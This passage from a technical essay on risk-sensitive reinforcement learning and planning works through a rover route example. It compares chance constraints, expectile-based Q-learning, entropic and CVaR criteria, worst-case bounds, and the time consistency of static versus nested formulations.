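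A standard repair is to penalise only overruns. If the penalty is on squared overruns above the mean, the coin flip still loses to the certain 10 once k exceeds 0.4. Penalising squared overruns above a fixed target solves the problem, because a lower cost can then never raise the score. With a target of 10, the coin flip scores 5 and the certain cost scores 10. The planner still has to track the cost so far, but it can no longer improve its score by wasting anything.

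### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint sets an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the planner minimises expected cost among the policies that respect it. A limit of 100% rules out no policies, so the planner just minimises expected cost. A limit of zero allows only policies that can't fail, and the planner still ranks those by expected cost rather than by their worst case.

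Suppose failure means any trouble on the way. A 1% limit allows all three routes, and the rover takes Direct because it has the lowest mean. Any stricter limit excludes both Direct and Ridge and leaves only Detour. The rover never chooses Ridge, because the constraint counts a loss of 100 and a loss of 1,000 as one failure each.

With a limit on failure, a tiny change in risk can also change the choice. The electrical fault raises the probability of trouble on Direct and Ridge to 1.0001%, so under the 1% limit the rover switches to Detour. Under a 2% limit, the fault would not change the choice. Few designers could justify their limit, or their estimate of the risk, to four decimal places.

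Defining failure by its severity addresses the first problem. If only a cost above 500 counts as failure, a 0.5% limit rules out Direct but allows Ridge, which becomes the best choice. A designer can also set several limits, for example 5% for minor trouble and 0.1% for the loss of the rover. Constrained MDPs can include such limits, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. The best policy in a constrained MDP may be random. With a 0.5% limit on trouble of any kind, tossing a coin to choose between Direct and Detour meets the limit exactly and has a mean cost of 25, 5 less than always taking Detour.

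Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed a learning method for this kind of limit. They mark some states as error states, which end the run, and define a policy's risk as the probability of entering one. This probability equals the expected total of a signal that is 1 on entering an error state and 0 at every other step, so a Bellman recursion can compute it like any other undiscounted expected total.

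Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises ξ times the expected reward minus the risk. It starts at ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy, and raises ξ until the risk reaches the limit. If reward and risk have the same discount factor, this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ from the reward for an error, so setting a limit on risk is a way to find the penalty. They prefer to set the limit directly because a designer who picks a penalty doesn't know in advance what risk will result. They also think it inappropriate to weigh an explosion in a chemical plant against the plant's yield when lives are at stake.

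However, searching over penalties can miss good policies. Suppose three plans have failure probabilities of 0, 0.5% and 1% and mean costs of 30, 27 and 20. A limit of 0.6% allows the rover to use the first two plans, and the second has the lower mean cost. But the second plan beats the first only if the penalty for failure is below 600, and it beats the third only if the penalty is above 1,400, so no penalty makes it the best of the three. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their method is a heuristic and that its policies are generally suboptimal.

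The learnt controller was tested on a tank that feeds a distillation column. It had to keep the outflow near 0.8 for 16 steps while a random inflow could push the tank level out of bounds. With a 10% limit on the risk of leaving those bounds, its total squared deviation from the target averaged 0.020, against 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. Much of this advantage probably came from seeing the tank level, since the earlier method fixed all its outflows in advance. When the learnt controller could not see the level either, its deviation was 0.062, worse than the analytical method's, although it did slightly better than that method at a 20% limit.

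### Learning more from bad surprises

Mihatsch and Neuneier changed the learning rule instead of the score. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, first described the rule, which has a parameter κ between −1 and 1. Let δ again be the surprise and η the learning rate. Rewritten for costs, the update is

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \eta \times \begin{cases} (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ (1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

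At κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the policy approaches the minimax policy. A negative κ makes the learner risk-seeking.

For a single choice, an entry settles at the value where the weighted bad surprises balance the weighted good ones, which statisticians call an expectile. At κ = 0.5, bad surprises count three times as much as good ones, and the scores are 39.4 for Direct, 22.9 for Ridge and 30 for Detour. Direct has the lowest score for κ below about 0.05, Ridge from there to 0.83, and Detour above that. Even at κ = 0.9, the electrical fault raises Detour's score only to 30.02.

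Neuneier and Mihatsch tried the rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. With κ = 0.9 the investor bought in only five of the possible situations, and with κ = 1 it never bought. In 10,000 simulated runs from a risky starting point, κ values of 0.2 and 0.4 reduced the losses without noticeably changing the gains. A variance penalty would have penalized the gains too. However, these results come from an invented market whose state consisted only of the current price and investment.

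A given κ is hard to interpret over many steps because the rule reweights each surprise separately. Suppose accidents on Direct come in two stages, a warning with probability 10% and then an accident with probability 10% if there was a warning. The total costs and their probabilities are unchanged, but at κ = 0.5 and without discounting, Direct's score rises from 39.4 to 72.5. A designer can't determine the final policy's risk from κ and has to measure it in simulation.

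Learning also slows as κ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the convergence guarantee requires about six times as many updates at κ = 0.83 as at κ = 0. Neuneier and Mihatsch suggest a higher learning rate as a partial remedy.

Geibel and Wysotzki found that κ made no difference in the tank task. The learner set the outflow to 0.8 for every value of κ, which kept the deviation at zero but ignored the limits on the tank level. They conclude that this rule and variance-based methods are unsuited to the problem. But their set-up assigned no cost to leaving the permitted range, so a policy with zero deviation had the best possible mean, variance and worst case. If overflow had carried a cost, κ could have affected the choice of policy.

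## Does more risk aversion always buy a better worst case?

Coraluppi and Marcus showed that increasing θ can worsen both the mean cost and the worst case, even though the entropic criterion moves from the mean to the worst case as θ grows.

They compare policies on just two numbers, the mean cost and the worst-case cost. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both. A policy is efficient if no other policy dominates it, where two policies with the same pair of numbers count as one. In practice a designer chooses from a family of policies by adjusting a parameter such as θ, and Coraluppi and Marcus set three tests for such a family:

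- It is efficient if every policy in it is efficient.
- It is complete if it is efficient and leaves out no efficient policy.
- It is monotonic if moving the parameter one way never worsens the mean and moving it the other way never worsens the worst case.

If a family is monotonic, a designer who finds the worst case too high knows which way to move the parameter. On the original three routes, the entropic criterion passes all three tests. Direct, Ridge and Detour are all efficient, and as θ rises, the criterion selects them in order of increasing mean and decreasing worst case.

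### The counterexample

Coraluppi and Marcus's counterexample is a single choice among three actions.

| Action | Possible costs | Mean | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, with equal chance | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01, 1.01 or 2.01, with chances 1%, 98% and 1% | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | always 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |

Action 1 dominates action 2, since it has the lower mean and the lower worst case. Writing cosh θ for the average of exp(θ) and exp(−θ), the certainty equivalents of the first two actions are

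$$\rho_\theta(\text{action 1}) = 1 + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\cosh\theta$$

$$\rho_\theta(\text{action 2}) = 1.01 + \frac{1}{\theta}\log(0.98 + 0.02\cosh\theta)$$

and action 3 stays at 1.02.

| θ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.050 | 1.011 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.240 | 1.015 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.434 | 1.021 | 1.02 | 3 |

The criterion picks action 2 for every θ between about 0.02 and 0.93. When θ passes 0.02, the mean and worst-case costs both rise by 0.01. The worst case improves only when θ passes 0.93, so the family is neither efficient nor monotonic. The criterion picks action 2 at small θ because it penalizes variance there, and action 2 has a fiftieth of the variance of action 1. Action 2's worst case has a probability of only 1%, so it has little effect on the choice until θ is much larger.

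*Optimality and robustness in path-planning under initial uncertainty* (2021) makes a similar criticism of the exponential criterion for a vehicle that sets off before its target is known. The criterion approaches the worst-case solution only in the limit, which makes it "not very useful" for weighing the worst case against the average.

A good reply to the counterexample is that action 2 can be a reasonable choice. Action 1 costs 2 in half of all runs, whereas action 2 costs more than 1.01 in one run out of a hundred. Many people would accept a mean cost 0.01 higher to make high costs that much rarer, and action 2 looks like a mistake only to someone who cares about nothing except the mean and the worst case. Action 2 also has a lower CVaR than action 1 for any tail fraction between about 1% and 98%, but it never has the lowest CVaR of the three actions.

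The electrical fault strengthens the reply. Direct then has both the lowest mean and the lowest worst case, so it dominates the other two routes and is the only efficient policy. The entropic criterion fails the efficiency test here too, because it still picks Ridge for a wide range of θ. Most operators would also choose Ridge, and they would be right to, because it is far less likely to lose the 1,000. Efficiency in this sense has the same weakness as minimax, because its worst-case measure ignores how likely the loss is.

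### A bound on the worst case

Coraluppi and Marcus proposed a mixed criterion instead. The designer sets a bound on the worst-case cost, and the planner minimises the expected cost among the policies that stay within it. On the original three routes, the planner chooses Detour for bounds from 30 up to 120, Ridge from 120 up to 1,010, and Direct for bounds of 1,010 or more. No route meets a bound below 30. In the counterexample, the planner chooses action 3 for bounds from 1.02 up to 2 and action 1 for bounds of 2 or more, but never action 2. The bound is in units of cost, such as the energy in the rover's battery, so it can be easier to set than θ.

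The family of mixed policies passes all three tests. If another policy dominated the one the planner chose, it would also meet the bound. Its mean could not be lower, because the planner has already found the lowest mean, so it would have to tie on the mean and have a better worst case. The planner must rule this out by breaking ties in favour of the better worst case, a step that Coraluppi and Marcus leave implicit. The family is complete because the planner must choose any given efficient policy when the bound equals that policy's worst case. Any policy that met this bound with a lower mean would dominate the efficient one. The family is monotonic because a looser bound only adds policies to choose from, which can't raise the lowest mean. Tightening the bound can't raise the worst case either, because the policy chosen under the looser bound would then dominate the new one.

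Efficient policies never need to randomise. A coin toss between Direct and Ridge has a mean of 20.5, halfway between their means, but its worst case is 1,010, the larger of their worst cases. Direct has the same worst case and a lower mean of 20, so it dominates the coin toss. The same argument works for any pair of policies. It fails when the limit applies to the probability of failure, because randomising averages probabilities as well as means. Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, found the same contrast for systems, such as power plants, that must keep up their average output over every short stretch of time. Deterministic policies with finite memory are enough if the guarantee must always hold, but a guarantee that need only hold with a given probability requires randomisation in general.

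Among routes that meet the bound, the mixed criterion considers only the mean. Suppose the rover has a fourth route, which costs 10 with probability 5/6 and 100 with probability 1/6. Its mean is 25 and its worst case is 100, so it is efficient, and the mixed criterion selects it under a bound of 110. The entropic criterion doesn't pick this route at any θ, because either Ridge or Detour always has a lower certainty equivalent. The entropic family can therefore leave out efficient policies as well as include dominated ones. It is less clear whether leaving this one out is a flaw, since the route has a one-in-six chance of costing 100 and its mean is only 5 lower than Detour's. If the electrical fault is possible, the mixed criterion picks Direct under every bound that any route can meet.

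### What the guarantee costs in memory

Suppose the rover has to make two trips and the bound of 200 applies to their total cost. The best plan takes Ridge first. If that trip costs 20, the rover has 180 left and can take Ridge again. If it costs 120, only 80 remain, and the rover has to take Detour. This plan has a mean of 42.09 and a worst case of 150. A controller that doesn't store the first trip's cost can take Ridge only once, which raises the mean to 51.

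The best action therefore depends on the accumulated cost even when the rover can see exactly where it is. Neither the expected-cost criterion nor minimax needs this record when the state is visible. One way to keep it is to add the remaining budget b to the state. After a step that costs c, the new budget is

$$b' = \frac{b - c}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by γ expresses the budget in the costs of the next step, which discounting has made cheaper.

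*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a mining robot that earns a reward of 100 for extracting ore, with a discount factor of ½. The ore is one type with probability 0.9 and another type otherwise, and the robot can't see which. A tool made for one type ruins the job if used on the other. A safe tool works 60% of the time and does no harm when it fails. A sensor identifies the type but takes one step.

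| Plan | Mean reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for the likelier type | 45 | 0 |
| Try the safe tool twice, then the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Try the safe tool once, then the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Use the sensor first | 25 | 25 |

With a guaranteed minimum of 5, the best plan is to try the safe tool twice and use the sensor if both attempts fail. The robot learns nothing about the ore from a failed attempt, so it has the same beliefs after one failure as after two, but it has to act differently because discounting doubles the required minimum at every step. After one failure the minimum is 10, and another safe attempt still guarantees 12.5. After two failures it is 20, which only the sensor can guarantee.

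Chatterjee and colleagues compute in advance which actions keep the guaranteed minimum payoff within reach, treating chance as an opponent, and then let an ordinary planner maximise the mean payoff using only those actions. As under minimax, errors in the probabilities of possible transitions can't break the guarantee, though they can lower the mean. In a standard test where a robot samples rocks, the mean stayed at about 15.7 for guaranteed minimums up to 6 and fell to 11.3 when the minimum exceeded 6.5. In a maze, however, the mean fell steadily as the guaranteed minimum rose, from about 7,137 to 6,161.

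Coraluppi and Marcus had been less strict about problems with no final step. They plan for a finite number of steps and then follow any fixed policy. This brings the mean within a chosen tolerance of the best but may exceed the bound by that tolerance. Their method also takes a lot of computation if the state is hidden. The controller combines the worst-case records that minimax needs with a description of the expected cost, and their upper bound on its size is the product of the sizes of these two parts. With two actions, two observations and five steps remaining, the description of the expected cost alone can require 2³¹ (about two billion) linear pieces.

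The problem is much more manageable if the state is visible and costs are whole numbers, because a bound of 200 then allows at most 201 different budgets in each state. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, use this limit in what they call beyond worst-case synthesis. Their method copies each state once for every possible accumulated cost, deletes the copies from which the bound can no longer be guaranteed, and minimises the expected cost over the rest. Coraluppi and Marcus had described the same criterion 16 years earlier, though Bruyère and colleagues believed they were the first to consider such policies.

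Bruyère and colleagues give the example of a commuter who must reach work within an hour. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. Of the plans that always meet the limit, the fastest on average is to try the train, and to go home and cycle if it is delayed three times in a row. This takes about 37.6 minutes on average and never more than 59. Minimising either the average or the worst case alone takes polynomial time in such problems, but they proved that minimising the average under a worst-case limit is NP-hard. The running time of their method grows with the size of the limit, so measuring costs in hundredths of a unit could mean a hundred times as many states.

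A worst-case guarantee can leave expected performance almost unchanged when it applies to the long-run average instead of the total. The controller follows the policy with the best average for a long stretch, then checks the result. If it has fallen short, it switches to the worst-case policy until it has made up the loss. As the stretches get longer, a shortfall becomes exponentially less likely, while the recovery time grows only polynomially. So if the controller can stay in a part of the model where the guarantee is achievable, the average can come as close as desired to the best possible. A rover with a limited battery can't do this, because later savings don't restore the energy it has spent. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines a worst-case guarantee with a level of performance that the system must reach with high probability,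 instead of with a good average.

### Every entropic policy at once

A designer who prefers the entropic criterion can avoid choosing θ in advance by computing the best policy for every θ. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for problems with a fixed number of steps. The result, called the optimality front, is a list of policies with the range of θ over which each is best.

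The list is always finite, because two policies tie only when their averages of exponentials are equal, and two different sums of exponentials can be equal at only finitely many values of θ. A policy can appear on the list more than once. With the electrical fault, Direct is best when θ is very small and again when θ is large enough. If the rewards and probabilities are random, each switch from one policy to the next almost always changes the action in only one state at one time step.

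The algorithm saves time by skipping values of θ that can't change the choice. At θ = 0, suppose the best action leads the next best by Δ and all outcomes lie within a range of width R. An inequality called Hoeffding's lemma implies that risk aversion adds at most θR²/8 to the certainty equivalent of the best action, and it can't reduce that of any other. The best action therefore stays best at least until

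$$\theta = \frac{8\Delta}{R^2}$$

In Coraluppi and Marcus's counterexample, Δ is 0.01 and R is 2.01, so the algorithm can jump straight to θ = 0.0198, just below the true switch at 0.0204. From 0.0198 it continues with a similar bound, which lets θ grow by at least a fraction Δ/R before the choice changes. Close to a switch these jumps become tiny, so the algorithm takes small fixed steps instead. It works backwards from the last time step and splits the range of θ whenever it finds a switch. In a test with two actions it needed 22 evaluations, while an evenly spaced grid of the same precision needed 800.

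Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove a related result for discounted problems that never end. For any discount factor, some stationary policy that minimises the expected cost remains optimal over a range of small positive θ. A little risk aversion may therefore only select among policies that already minimise the expected cost.

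Marthe and colleagues tested their algorithm on a shop that can store ten items and reorders ten times. The front contained only 20 policies, although the theoretical limit on their number grows exponentially with the number of states and steps. The designer can then evaluate all 20 on whatever measure matters and keep the best, without interpreting θ. The table gives the chance that the shop's profit is at most a given share of the best achievable mean.

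| Policy | At most 25% of the mean | At most 50% of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean | 0.011% | 0.57% |
| Best on the front | 0.0013% | 0.33% |
| Best with a record of past profit | 0.00006% | 0.08% |

The front reduces the risk of a very bad result almost ninefold compared with the policy with the best mean, but the policy that remembers past profit reduces it a further twentyfold. CVaR, the average profit over the worst 5% of runs, rose only slightly, from 31.45 to 32.54, and the paper doesn't give the best achievable figure for comparison.

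In a cliff world, where rewards come only from reaching the goal or falling, the safest policy on the front fell in 3.72% of runs, compared with 4.50% for the policy with the best mean. The paper gives 3.72% as the lowest possible rate but lists 3.38% for a competing method, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. At very high risk aversion, the agent avoided the cliff and stopped trying to reach the goal.

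A designer who has the whole front can also calculate each policy's mean and worst case and delete the dominated policies, which would remove action 2 from the counterexample. Deleting them doesn't recover efficient policies that the entropic criterion never selects, including those that depend on past costs. For the rover's two trips, the front contains Direct twice, Ridge twice and Detour twice. Only Detour twice stays within the bound of 200, and its mean is 60, compared with 42.09 for the plan that depends on the cost so far.

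## Does a cautious plan stay cautious over time?

A planner that applies the entropic criterion to discounted costs becomes bolder as time passes, even if nothing about its task changes. Suppose it has reached step k. An exponential penalty lets it ignore the costs already paid, so only the remaining cost matters. Seen from the start, that remaining cost is γᵏD, where D is the discounted cost counted afresh from step k. Its certainty equivalent is

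$$\rho_\theta(\gamma^k D) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E\big[e^{\theta\gamma^k D}\big] = \gamma^k\,\rho_{\theta\gamma^k}(D)$$

The factor γᵏ in front is the same for every action, so it can't change the choice. At step k the planner therefore acts as if its risk parameter were θγᵏ. Coraluppi and Marcus give the same relation one step at a time. This is why the tree search of Santos and colleagues uses a smaller parameter at each deeper level.

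With γ = 0.99, the effective parameter is 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and about 1% after 460. For small θ, this happens because the criterion is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and discounting multiplies the mean by γᵏ but the variance by γ²ᵏ. The variance therefore counts for less and less relative to the mean.

Suppose the rover chooses among the three routes at every step, with γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.05, and the drives are independent. It takes Detour for about the first 25 drives, then Ridge until about drive 550, and Direct after that. The routes are as risky as before, but by drive 550 discounting has reduced a loss of 1,000 to about 4 in the units of the first drive, and the planner gives little weight to a 1% chance of losing 4.

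The best policy is therefore no longer stationary. If step costs are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, Coraluppi and Marcus's formula requires planning 917 steps ahead to get within 0.01 of the optimum, with a possibly different rule for each step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Stratton Jaquette with proving in 1976 that, if the number of states is finite, some optimal policy is "ultimately stationary", meaning that it stops changing after some step. They add that this can fail with infinitely many states.

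Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand (1997), in *Controlled Markov chains with discounted risk-sensitive criteria*, studied when to replace a machine. They proved that some optimal policy is a threshold rule that eventually stops changing over time, and that the rule it settles on is also optimal for a risk-neutral owner. If breakdowns are the main risk, one would expect a cautious owner to replace machines early at first and let later ones run longer. Few owners would choose this pattern, because a breakdown in year twenty costs as much when it happens as one in year one. Avila Godoy (1999), in *Controlled Markov chains with exponential risk-sensitive criteria*, derived general conditions for orderly policies of this kind and applied them to replacement, resource allocation, job scheduling and inventory control.

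### A plan rejected halfway

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if solving it again at a later stage, after some of the uncertainty has resolved, leaves the original plan optimal. The discounted entropic plan passes this test if the controller keeps count of the steps. If the controller instead replans at every step with the original θ, it takes Detour every time and never carries out the bolder part of its plan.

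For CVaR, keeping count of the steps isn't enough. This example uses numbers from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023), with each reward subtracted from 100 to make a cost. A rover reaches a plain or a slope with equal probability. On the plain, the run costs 90. On the slope, the rover can go round, which costs 100, or climb, which costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Costs are not discounted, and the designer minimises CVaR at α = 0.7, the mean cost over the worst 70% of runs.

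| Time of assessment | Go round | Climb | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 97.1 | 107.1 | Go round |
| On reaching the slope | 100 | 85.7 | Climb |

Before the start, a plan to climb has a 20% chance of a failed climb and a 50% chance of ending up on the plain. Together these make up exactly the worst 70% of runs, so successful climbs don't count. Once the rover is on the slope, failed climbs make up only 40% of the possible runs, so successful ones make up the rest of the worst 70% and lower its average. The odds of a successful climb from the slope are the same as before, but the rover is now comparing a different set of runs. The same reversal happens for every α between 0.6 and about 0.78.

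### Static and nested criteria

The plan made before the start uses a static criterion, which assesses the total cost of the whole run once. A nested criterion applies a risk measure ρ afresh at every step, to the values of the possible next states:

$$v(x) = \min_a \big[\,c(x,a) + \gamma\,\rho\big(v(y)\big)\big]$$

This is the generalised Bellman equation of Littman and Szepesvári with ρ in place of the average. It is time-consistent because the action in each state depends only on what can still happen from there.

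In the slope example, nested CVaR at α = 0.7 gives the slope a value of 85.7, the plain 90 and the start 88.8. The rover plans to climb, and climbing is still the best action under nested CVaR when it reaches the slope. However, the mean cost over the worst 70% of runs under this plan is 107.1, so the nested score of 88.8 badly understates it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that static and nested criteria are equivalent without discounting. That is true of the entropic criterion but not of CVaR, since the static and nested forms lead to different actions in this example, which has no discounting.

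Nesting can also compound caution. In the earlier version of Direct where a warning comes before every accident, the chance of a warning is 10%, and so is the chance of an accident after a warning. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 110. Nested CVaR first averages over the worst tenth of what can follow a warning, which is the accident, and then over the worst tenth of what can happen at the start, which is the warning. The result is 1,010, the same as minimax. Over many steps the effect is extreme even for a mild α. If a disaster requires 20 coin tosses in a row to go wrong, its probability is about one in a million, but nested CVaR at α = 0.5 gives the same value as if the disaster were certain.

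Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, describe the choice between static and nested criteria as a modelling choice. A static criterion may let an agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control. A nested criterion discourages entering such states at every step, which can be desirable or overly conservative depending on the application.

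Limits on the probability of failure raise the same issue. *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, by Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, gives an example in which an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and maximises its expected reward, subject to at least a 50% chance of a positive result. Without randomising, the best plan earns 1.12 on average and succeeds 52% of the time. But in one of the intermediate states it takes a gamble that succeeds only 20% of the time, which an agent that applied the limit again on arrival would refuse. Enforcing the limit separately in each state removes the conflict but lowers the average to 0.92. If the agent may randomise, the average falls only from 1.32 to 1.29.

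### Remembering the cost so far

A designer who wants to use the static criterion can keep the controller to its original plan by giving it more memory. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* adds two numbers to the state, the discounted cost paid so far and the current discount γᵏ. The best policy is then a fixed rule on this larger state, and value iteration can find it. For a power mean, the ratio of the two numbers is enough. The entropic criterion needs only γᵏ, which is determined by the time step k.

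CVaR fits the same scheme if we use its formula with a trial threshold z. For a given z, the planner only has to minimise the expected overrun above it, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the cost so far. The planner then searches for the best z. In the slope example at α = 0.7, the best threshold is 90. The expected overrun is 10 for going round and 24 for climbing, so a rover that remembers the threshold goes round as planned when it reaches the slope.

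The main practical cost is computation, as in Smith and Chapman's stormwater problem, because the accumulated cost can take very many values.

Defourny and colleagues also question the idea of a static criterion, because it makes decisions depend on events that can no longer happen. If the plain cost 0 instead of 90, the best plan at α = 0.7 would be to climb, with a score of 42.9 against 71.4 for going round. The rover on the slope would therefore act differently because of the cost of a plain it will never cross. Someone responsible for a hundred such missions has a good reason to accept this, since they will also be judged on the runs that cross the plain. With only one rover, already on the slope, I find it hard to see why the plain should affect the decision.

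### Letting the tail level change

The other way to extend the state is to carry a tail level that changes from step to step. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved that, for a fixed policy, CVaR splits over the next states y as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_y p_y\,\alpha_y\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_y}(C \mid y), \qquad \sum_y p_y\,\alpha_y = \alpha$$

where p_y is the probability of y and the maximum runs over levels α_y between 0 and 1. At the maximum, α_y is the share of the runs through y that belong to the worst fraction α of all runs.

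In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning method by letting the controller choose the best action for every state and tail level. A tail level lies between 0 and 1, so it is much easier to put on a grid than an accumulated cost. The method was also meant to find the best policy for every starting α at once. Several groups built on it, including one that planned the motion of automated vehicles.

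Hau and colleagues showed that the method can fail. In the slope example at α = 0.5, going round has a CVaR of 100 and climbing has a CVaR of 114, so the best possible value is 100. The method returns 96, which no policy achieves, and a finer grid doesn't help. The error arises because the method lets the rover choose after the tail level on the slope is known, so it can go round at levels below 0.6 and climb at levels above. A real rover can't observe that level. In the real problem, the designer fixes a plan first, and the tail then consists of the runs that turn out worst under it. The formula remains correct for evaluating a policy that ignores the tail level, and Hau and colleagues confirm that methods based on accumulated cost are unaffected. They also prove that a similar decomposition works for value at risk.

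Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that no algorithm can find a single policy, based only on the state and the tail level, that is optimal for every starting α. The slope example shows why. At a starting α of 0.3, the best plan is to go round, and the whole tail lies on the slope, where it covers 60% of the runs. At a starting α of 0.8, the best plan is to climb, and the tail again covers 60% of the runs on the slope. A single policy would therefore have to both go round and climb at the same state and tail level. Godbout and Durand's proof uses a version with three actions, in which three starting levels require different actions at the same tail level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

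The counterexample had contradicted earlier claims by Feinberg and Ding. Their paper *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* treats the number that the method computes as a criterion in its own right, the dynamically augmented CVaR. This criterion is time-consistent, and they give an algorithm that constructs an optimal policy for it from a given starting level. Nested CVaR is the related case in which the tail level stays fixed. But the new criterion is only a lower bound on static CVaR, so a designer can't treat the 96 in the slope example as a guarantee about the worst half of runs.

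### Nesting the exponential penalty

Nesting the entropic criterion gives a policy that needs neither a clock nor a record of past costs. If step costs depend only on the state and action, one recursion covers the static criterion and two nested forms that Porteus and Eagle proposed in 1975:

$$v_k(x) = \min_a \big[\,c(x,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{\theta_k}\big(v_{k+1}(y)\big)\big]$$

| Form | Risk parameter θₖ |
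|---|---|
| Static | θγᵏ⁺¹ |
| Porteus | θ |
| Eagle | θγ |

Porteus assesses the future cost and then discounts the result, while Eagle discounts the cost before assessing it. As the table shows, Eagle's form is the same as Porteus's with a slightly smaller θ. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used a similar recursion in 1995 for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

In both nested forms the risk parameter stays constant, so some stationary policy is optimal. Coraluppi and Marcus note that value iteration and policy iteration can find it. With θ = 0.05, the rover takes Detour on its thousandth drive as well as its first.

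An example by Jaquette, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through in terms of rewards, shows that this steadiness can lower the average reward. An agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. One pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The discount factor is ½ and the risk parameter is 1. The static plan takes the safer gamble once and the riskier one from then on. The nested plan always takes the safer gamble, which pays 1.4 on average, compared with 2 for the riskier one.

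A nested policy also loses the link to expected utility. Coraluppi and Marcus point out that, in general, there is no function of the total cost whose expected value these policies minimise. This is because the score depends on when uncertainty resolves. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the rover incurs a cost of 100 or nothing at step 10, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.05. Porteus's form gives a score of 24.8 if the coin lands at the first step and 30.1 if it lands just before the cost is incurred. The total cost has the same distribution in both cases, so any expected utility of the total would be the same too. The static entropic criterion gives 24.2 both times.

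Some designers may welcome this sensitivity, since early news leaves time to prepare. But if the rover can't act on the news, giving something up to get it early is hard to justify.

### Which risk measures decompose?

Santos and colleagues write that the entropic measure is the only risk measure with a dynamic programming decomposition. This claim holds only under several conditions, because the nested criteria also have recursions, and so does CVaR once the state includes the accumulated cost.

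Planning backwards replaces everything that can follow a state with a single number. For a static criterion, this works only if scoring those numbers gives the same result as scoring the total cost directly. Defourny and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in finance, report that this restricts the choice mainly to criteria of the form

$$f^{-1}\big(E[f(C)]\big)$$

for some increasing function f. These are the certainty equivalents of expected-utility theory. A standard risk measure must also rise by exactly 10 if every outcome costs 10 more. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* notes that only an exponential f gives a certainty equivalent that is also a convex risk measure, meaning one that has this property, never prefers higher costs and never penalises diversification. The mean is the limiting case as θ goes to zero.

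The claim therefore holds when the recursion can use only the original state and the date, and the criterion meets three conditions. The criterion must assess the total cost once, depend only and continuously on the distribution of that cost, and rise by exactly the amount of any sure cost that is added. The worst case doesn't meet these conditions because it isn't continuous, and power means don't because adding a sure cost doesn't raise them by that amount. Value at risk decomposes only if a tail level is added to the state.

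### What caution costs a learner

Mortensen and Talebi studied how many samples a learner needs under the nested entropic criterion. Their learner can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. It estimates the transition probabilities from the answers and then runs value iteration. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. With S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to learn the optimal values in the hardest problems lies between

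$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2}\,e^{\theta/(1-\gamma)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,e^{2\theta/(1-\gamma)}$$

The corresponding number for a risk-neutral learner is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), which has no exponential factor. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter after discounting. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the exponential factors are as follows.

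| θ | Factor in the lower bound | Factor in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 490 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

These formulas are not a guide for θ close to zero, where both grow without limit although the problem approaches ordinary risk-neutral learning.

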